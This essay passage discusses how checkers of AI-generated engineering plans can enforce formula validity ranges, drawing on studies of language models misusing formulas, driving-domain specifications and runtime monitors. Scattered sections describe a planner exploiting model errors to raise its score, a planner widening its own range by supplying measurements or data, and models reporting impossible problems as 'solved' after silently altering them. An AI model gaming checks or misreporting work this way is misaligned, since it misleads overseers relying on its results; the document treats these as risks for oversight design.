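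Models can agree closely and still all be wrong because the flow regime has changed. Suppose somebody fits ten power laws to different samples of turbulent pipe data centred on Re = 30,000, and their exponents differ by about 0.01. At Re = 1,500, twenty times lower, their predictions differ by only about 3 percent, but the true heat transfer is a quarter of the predicted value. A penalty based on that disagreement would hardly affect the pumping plan, because none of the models was fitted to laminar data. A written lower limit works here because whoever wrote it already knew that the regime changes.

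### Do language models respect the range of a formula?

If the planner is a language model, it may have learned the limits of the formulas it uses. However, *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) judged that language models' understanding of where a formula is valid "remains limited". Since then, nobody appears to have directly tested in print whether language models respect the stated ranges of engineering correlations such as Dittus–Boelter, though two studies from 2026 come close.

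*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) tested 13 models on 420 calculations about hypersonic flight, where the air moves many times faster than sound. An AI judge, which the researchers compared with a human expert on 62 answers, labelled the errors. The most common error was choosing the wrong formula, at about 18 percent of the labels. GPT-5.2, the best model in the test, proved one result with a theory that holds only at moderate supersonic speeds. Its conclusion was still correct, so marking only final answers would have missed the mistake. A calculator added only 2 to 3 points to the scores of the two models given one, which suggests that arithmetic was not the main problem. The study did not separate formulas used outside their ranges from other wrong choices, and newer models have since replaced those it tested.

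Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, tested language models on regime changes, mostly with formulas from atmospheric science. They wrote four versions of a problem for each of 72 physical mechanisms. In the first, the standard formula holds. In the second, one quantity has changed enough that the formula fails. The third adds a sentence with the correct formula, and the fourth adds only a warning that the standard one doesn't apply. One problem is to calculate how fast a tiny particle settles in air. The standard formula gives 4.16 micrometres per second, but the correct value is 7.16 because the particle is so small that air no longer acts on it as a continuous fluid.

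For 16 configurations of openly available models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower when the standard formula failed. Of the wrong answers, 32 to 69 percent were within 2 percent of the standard formula's value, so the models had evidently used it. The warning alone raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 8.4 points, while providing the correct formula closed most of the gap. On 17 of the mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 23 percent unaided, 54 percent with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97 percent with only the right formula.

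The models' judgement of a formula was only loosely connected to their use of it. DeepSeek V4 Flash called the standard formula invalid in 32 percent of the problems where the formula failed and 6 percent of those where it held. But the model's wrong answers matched the standard formula about equally often whether it had called the formula valid (52 percent) or not (53 percent).

Training for correct answers did not fix this. Ran and colleagues rewarded two small models for correct final answers, and accuracy rose. But on the problems they learned, the models became 10 and 15 points worse at telling where the standard formula applied. Adding a reward for correctly judging the formula's validity improved that judgement, even on mechanisms absent from the training. A developer who wants a planner to respect validity ranges would therefore probably have to train and test for that directly.

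The weak effect of the warnings may matter less in planning than in these tests. A test question fixes the conditions, so a model that detects that the formula doesn't apply still needs another one. A planner can change the conditions instead. In the pumping example, it could increase the flow speed until Dittus–Boelter applied again, without needing the laminar formula.

### Might a capable planner respect the limits anyway?

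The strongest models already do much better than these averages. On 46 problems from a separate benchmark, where the usual method fails, every frontier model that Ran and colleagues tested with extended reasoning scored 97 to 99 percent. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A planner as capable as the models with extended reasoning would probably recognize that flow at Re = 1,500 is laminar, which is a textbook fact.

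In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other contained a value or statement that made it impossible, such as a load greater than the beam's collapse load. The instructions did not warn that anything might be wrong. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Excluding one weak model that refused many problems as too hard, the models named the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections. Finding several of the flaws requires recognizing that a structure has passed from one regime to another, which is close to the skill a planner needs.

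The same study shows that a model can notice a limit and still not act on it. Three other recent models failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". One problem described a beam on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. The left end should lift by 3.49 mm, but the problem gave a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, ignored the gauge and gave the answer for a lifted end. A program that read only the status would miss the flaw, and in five of the 11 replies the correction appeared only in the prose.

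The wording of the allowed answers also changed the results. Yang and Wang retested four models, offering "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asking for a reason. Three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer sound ones. A plan checker encouraged to object would probably catch more bad plans but also delay more good ones.

These tests also did not reward using a bad formula. A planner judged by its predicted score does have that incentive, and if it can recognize where a model fails, it can also find failures that raise its score. In the solar-panel work, a search guided by a language model found the floating panels, and a separate coding agent, working with a human expert, identified them as a fault. Both systems could write programs about the physics, but the search was tasked with raising the score and the coding agent with checking it.

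This is a reason to give the planner and the checker different jobs, and to use the planner's knowledge without depending on it. A capable model's objections are most valuable for conditions that nobody has written down, such as that a solar panel needs something to hold it up. Checking a written limit, for example by comparing the Reynolds number with 10,000, is reliable and takes little compute. That check should run outside the planner, and the planner should not be able to switch it off the way users of Dlubal's design program can.

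## What would a model that checks AI plans need to state about its own range?

A checker that runs outside the planner can only compare a plan with machine-readable limits. Most engineering ranges are instead found in table headings, commentaries and reviewers' memories, and the engineer using a formula fills in whatever is missing. A plan-checking model usually combines several component models, such as one formula for friction and another for heat transfer, and it needs to state a range for each.

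### What the range should contain

Every component model should include its range as data that the checker can read, just as handbooks print a validity range beside a formula. The range has to specify how each input is defined, such as which flow speed to use, and name the geometry, the quantity predicted and the units. NASA's 2024 standard for models already requires recording the units of every input and output.

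The limits should apply to the inputs jointly. NRC reviewers come close to this when they plot pairs of inputs to find combinations with no data, and a program can consider all the inputs at once. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give one method. They centre a bell-shaped function α<sub>i</sub> on each recorded point, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. Then they combine the functions:

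$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition *x* counts as inside the range if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues used held-out data to set the threshold so that it should wrongly exclude at most a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10 percent.

The method was tested on recorded states of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In one test, a whole region was removed from the data. A convex hull around the remaining data wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of the points checked from that region, while the new method accepted 4.2 percent. But the new method also rejected many valid points. It accepted only 59 percent of the sampled points that were truly allowed for the vertical half of the system and 46 percent for the horizontal half, because the recorded states left much of the permitted space uncovered. In an artificial problem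 with five inputs and few data, the result depended heavily on how the width of the bell curves was chosen. The overlap with the true region was at most 3 percent under one rule and reached 59 percent under another. Boiling models have five to ten inputs, so this weakness matters for them.

Each limit should also come with the data and the reason behind it, as AISC's commentary does for steel joints. A checker can't use the reason, but a person who wants to move the limit needs it. NASA calls a record of this kind a data pedigree, which traces data from its source through every stage of processing. A record for Gnielinski's pipe formula, using measurements that Jaćimović and Genić collected, might look like this:

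| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Average Nu in a smooth, straight, round pipe |
| Inputs | Re, from the inside diameter and average speed; Pr |
| Limit on each input | Re from 4,000 to 10⁶; Pr from 0.5 to 500 |
| Joint limit from the tests | Pr up to 340, or 185 when Re is above 10,000 |
| Reason for the lower limit on Re | Flow below it may be partly laminar |
| Reason for the upper limit on Re | Trust in the equation's form; the tests stop at 522,000 |
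| Error | 21.8 percent (root mean square) over 915 runs |

### What the checker should do with it

The checker should test every step of a plan, not only the start and the end, as reactor programs test the conditions throughout a simulated accident. Even the flow in a single pipe can leave the range partway along. Water that enters a pipe at 20 °C with a Reynolds number of 5,000 and cools to 10 °C becomes about 30 percent more viscous, so it leaves with a Reynolds number of about 3,800, below Gnielinski's limit.

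Plans also need a margin from the limit. The planner that slowed its pump to save power always finished exactly on the lower limit, where a small drop in speed would take the flow out of range. The limit for planning should therefore be tighter than the one that monitors enforce during operation, by at least the error in the pump's controls.

The checker should reject a plan that leaves the range instead of printing a warning. This follows the strongest of the four arrangements that Kaizer and colleagues rank for reactor software. Rejecting a plan before it begins usually leaves things as they were. Stopping halfway is harder, since a chemical reactor or a shuttle in orbit can't simply be paused. The plan should name a safe state that the system can reach from each stage, and the checker should reject any stage that has none.

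When a plan goes beyond the model's range, the checker should lower the plan's score or require new tests, following AISI's lower resistance factors and AISC's rule of two full-scale tests. A fixed reduction is enough for engineers who take small steps. A planner tends to find plans that exploit a model's errors, so it could take the reduction once and then go as far as its score kept improving. The reduction therefore has to grow with distance from the data. No reasonable reduction would be enough across a change of regime, such as from turbulent to laminar flow in the pumping example. The checker should refuse those plans until somebody supplies a model for the new regime or runs tests there. Rejected plans are useful for choosing tests because they show where the planner predicts the largest gains.

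### Two models in a row

When one model feeds another, the first model's output has to fall inside the second model's range, and so does the uncertainty around that output. If model A predicts *f*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) with a possible error of ±δ, the inputs allowed for the pair are

$$D_{AB} = \{\,x \in D_A : [\,f_A(x)-\delta,\; f_A(x)+\delta\,] \subseteq D_B\,\}$$

where *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> are the two ranges.

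Suppose the planner in the earlier example chooses the pump pressure instead of choosing the flow speed directly. Model A is the Blasius friction formula, which gives the speed and so the Reynolds number. Model B is Gnielinski's formula, which turns the Reynolds number into a wall temperature. The pipe is again 10 mm wide and carries water at 20 °C with Pr = 7, and the wall may be at most 10 °C hotter than the water.

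The planner wants the least pumping power, so it looks for the lowest pressure at which Re is still 4,000. According to Blasius, that is 318 pascals per metre of pipe. The Moody chart's accuracy of about 15 percent is a reasonable allowance here too. Pressure loss rises with the 1.75th power of speed, so if friction is 15 percent higher than predicted, the speed falls by about 8 percent:

$$\mathrm{Re} = 4{,}000 \times 1.15^{-1/1.75} \approx 3{,}690$$

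That is outside the range of both formulas. A checker that looked only at the central prediction would have approved the plan.

To keep Re at 4,000 or more with the higher friction, the planner must aim for about 4,330. This raises the pressure gradient to 366 pascals per metre and the pumping power from 10 to about 12.4 milliwatts per metre, an increase of about 25 percent. The upper limit also falls. Blasius's printed limit of Re = 100,000 corresponds to about 88,900 pascals per metre, but if friction could be 15 percent lower than predicted, the planner must stay below about 75,500.

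The checker also has to carry the uncertainty into the final answer. At Re = 4,000, Gnielinski's formula gives a wall 5.5 °C hotter than the water. If the true heat transfer is 44 percent lower, which is twice the root-mean-square error in the record, the wall is 9.7 °C hotter and the plan passes only narrowly.

Plans that rely on longer chains of models are harder to approve because errors can accumulate. Suppose each of ten models adds an error of up to 10 percent and passes on the error it receives. If all ten overestimate, the final result could be too high by a factor of 2.6. If the errors are independent, the typical total error is about 32 percent. Component models often rest on the same experiments, so a checker should assume independence only where there is evidence for it.

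Existing standards give little help with this. NASA requires guidance on how a model should interface with linked models, but leaves the content of that guidance to the developers.

### Operational design domains

Vehicle engineers have already written limits for machines to read. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. ISO (2023) published a standard hierarchy of these conditions and a format for defining them, but the standard doesn't cover monitoring. OpenODD, a format from the vehicle-industry standards association ASAM (2025), puts an ODD into files that a program can read, with rules that include or exclude conditions. In its concept paper for the format, ASAM asks for conditions to be measurable and verifiable. The same requirement makes sense for plan checking,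 since a limit can't stop a plan if no sensor measures the quantity it applies to. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes a notation that links tests to operating conditions, much like recording the data behind each limit.

Research has since moved from describing operational design domains (ODDs) towards monitoring them on the road, according to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026). Some monitoring systems restrict what the vehicle does as it approaches a limit, before normal driving becomes unsafe. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats exits from the domain as inevitable on open roads. It breaks the claim that an exit is safe into three parts: that the vehicle measures the conditions correctly, that it recognises the exit, and that this recognition leads to a manoeuvre that brings it to a state of minimal risk.

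Detecting an exit from the stated range can fail silently. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) considers a vehicle that keeps driving outside its domain without detecting that it has left. If something then breaks, its ability to stop safely may depend on luck. Near a boundary, the vehicle could also cross in and out many times unnoticed, which is another reason to plan with a margin.

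An ODD describes the whole vehicle, so it is closer to a boiling model's application domain than to the region its tests cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that an AI system's model only approximates the ODD and will not adequately cover some parts of it. For example, the domain of a car built for Europe excludes Chinese traffic signs but includes rare European signs that nobody photographed, which the car may misread. A plan checker that used only the outer limits would also fail to flag cases inside them that its model covers poorly.

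### ASME's work on machine-learned models

ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists a subcommittee, VVUQ 70, for models that learn from data. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the NRC, describes the subcommittee's approach in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. The proposed framework covers only models that predict physical values. It starts from axioms, which are statements that must hold for any credible model, and a model is assessed by whether people can reasonably show that each axiom is true of it.

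The abstract's reason for starting there is that frameworks for judging models mostly collect errors that experts have met before, so they could miss a new kind. Dennis Bley had raised much the same worry about the NRC's framework. The proposal also treats physics-based models as data-driven models about which people know more than the data show. If that view is right, a plan checker could ask the same questions about Dittus–Boelter and a neural network, and some of them would have better answers for the older formula.

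The work is still at an early stage. ASME's March 2026 brochure lists eleven published documents on the credibility of models, none of them from VVUQ 70. One of the 16 recommendations in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) is that developers specify a model's verification, calibration, validation and application domains. They would then state separately the conditions used to fit the model, those used to test it, and those in which people may use it.

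### Software that carries its ranges

*Internal Forced Convection*, the documentation for a software catalogue of pipe formulas, shows how software can include validity ranges with its formulas. It gives each of six correlations a name that a program can call, ranges for its inputs, an estimated error and notes on where the numbers came from. The notes also mark what nobody could confirm. Petukhov's error band is the only one that the compilers checked against an accessible original source. For Sieder and Tate's formula, textbooks quote an error of 20 percent, while the original paper shows deviations of 4 to 63 percent depending on the fluid and the flow.

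The catalogue sets the upper limit for Dittus–Boelter at Re = 120,000, far below the 10⁶ in some tables, and traces it to a later version of the formula by McAdams. The stricter limit is a good choice because the formula gives much lower values than the others at high Re. The catalogue has no formula for Re between 2,300, where its laminar formulas end, and 3,000, where its first turbulent one starts, so a checker would have to refuse any plan in that range.

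The catalogue doesn't meet all the requirements above. Its limits are separate intervals for Re and Pr, and the documentation gives no rule for inputs outside them. The summary table also omits a Prandtl range for Sieder–Tate that is given in the notes further down, so a checker that read only the table would miss that limit. Someone still has to make sure the machine-readable version and the explanation agree.

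### People and markets have no Reynolds number

The Buckingham theorem lets engineers use dimensionless groups to apply a test on a small pipe to a large one, but there is no comparable theory for people. Suppose an AI system plans the operation of an electricity grid using a model of how households cut their use when prices rise, fitted to data from price changes of up to 10 percent. If the plan triples the price, no such theorem can connect the data to the new price. A trial in one city may also be weak evidence about another.

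A range can list the raw conditions of the data, such as the place, the years, the population and the size of the price change. For example, the Hazen–Williams rule has no Reynolds number, so handbooks restrict it to cool water in ordinary pipes. Such ranges will be narrow, and they should expire. NASA requires guidance on when changes in the real system make a model obsolete, and this would apply to any model of a market. Neither listing the conditions nor setting an expiry date helps to check a plan to do something on a new scale. The only evidence for that is a trial on a larger scale, which may carry the risk that the check was meant to prevent.

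### Variables that nobody listed

The old rules for grouted joints in oil platforms limited ratios and grout strength, but not the height of the bumps on the steel relative to the pile's diameter, so a checker had no such limit to test. Keeping limits on raw size as well as on dimensionless groups would partly solve this problem. The rules came from tests on much smaller piles, so a limit on diameter would have prevented extrapolation to larger ones even though nobody knew why diameter mattered. However, engineers would lose much of the benefit of dimensionless groups, and they would need a good reason to drop the raw limit for any given formula.

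A range can also include conditions that stayed the same in all the tests, such as the weld metal or the water's purity, and the checker can refuse plans that change them. Monitoring can catch some of the problems that the range misses, if the system stops when observations drift from the model's predictions. Monitoring works for slow problems, such as a joint that slips by a millimetre at a time. It gives no protection against sudden failure, and there is no good safeguard against a variable missing from the model if its first visible effect is the accident.

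### Images and text

An image is harder to check against a limit than a Reynolds number is, because it has millions of values and no printed range. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies three monitors in turn to a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with an allowed landing path. The second compares simple properties of the picture, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checks for patterns inside the network that are unlike those of its correct detections.

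To imitate bad conditions, they added fog, blur and noise to the pictures but left the position data unchanged, so the check on position and attitude could not detect the changes. In the heaviest fog, the network made errors on 29.3 percent of pictures. The monitor on image properties cut undetected errors to 1.2 percent, but it also rejected 66.6 percent of all pictures even though the network had read them correctly.

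Where an independent instrument such as a visibility sensor can measure the physical conditions, it is best to set the model's limits on those conditions instead of on the image. Limits are difficult to set for text, because adding the word "not" reverses an instruction but hardly changes any simple property of the sentence. A planner could be required to express its plan as a list of quantities, such as flow rates and temperatures, which the checker compares with ordinary limits. A person would then have to check the translation from words into quantities, because that step has no stated range.

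### When the planner influences its own range

An AI system could affect its limits without touching the checker. It may supply the checker's measurements, choose which tests engineers run, or create the data used to set the range. If developers update a range from operating records, a planner that works near the edge adds new points there, and the edge moves outwards. The method by Christensen and colleagues ignores exact repeats of a condition, but new conditions slightly further out would still extend the region. They warn that the region shows where data are dense, and that it includes unsafe conditions if they are in the records. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they treated earlier foam strikes as evidence that the next one would be harmless.

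The measurements should come from instruments that the planner doesn't control, and the limits should stay fixed while a plan runs. A new point should widen the range only if somebody has measured how close the system came to failing there. Setting the range is much harder if AI systems also write the component models and propose the tests, because people have to judge ranges for models they didn't build and may not fully understand.

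### Too many refusals

Operators will learn to override a checker that often refuses good plans. In the runway study, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of ordinary test pictures. With all three monitors, wrong results got through on only 10.5 percent of pictures, but the monitors rejected correct results on another 31.1 percent. About three in four rejections were false alarms.

The monitors also did only slightly better than rejecting pictures at random. They rejected about 41 percent of all pictures, and the network was still wrong on about 18 percent of those they accepted, or about 11 percent of all pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have cut the accepted errors to 12 percent of all pictures. Dario and colleagues used simple monitors to illustrate their approach, and they say that these still reject too many pictures for safety-critical use.

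Wrong refusals are a bigger problem in long plans. If a checker wrongly refuses 2 percent of steps, and the refusals are independent, only about 13 percent of sound 100-step plans will pass. The real share would probably be higher, because neighbouring steps usually have similar conditions. A planner that can read the checker's stated limits would avoid many refusals by planning within them from the start.

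If refusals remain common, it is better to replace the model with a more accurate one than to loosen its limit, as when Gnielinski's formula replaced Dittus–Boelter in the pumping example. Overrides should work like special approval in design codes, where the person who wants an exception has to present evidence to someone who can reject it. This works when there is time to review the case. In an emergency, or when a competitor's system has no checker, the pressure to override will be strongest and the review weakest, and changing how the range is written can't fix that.
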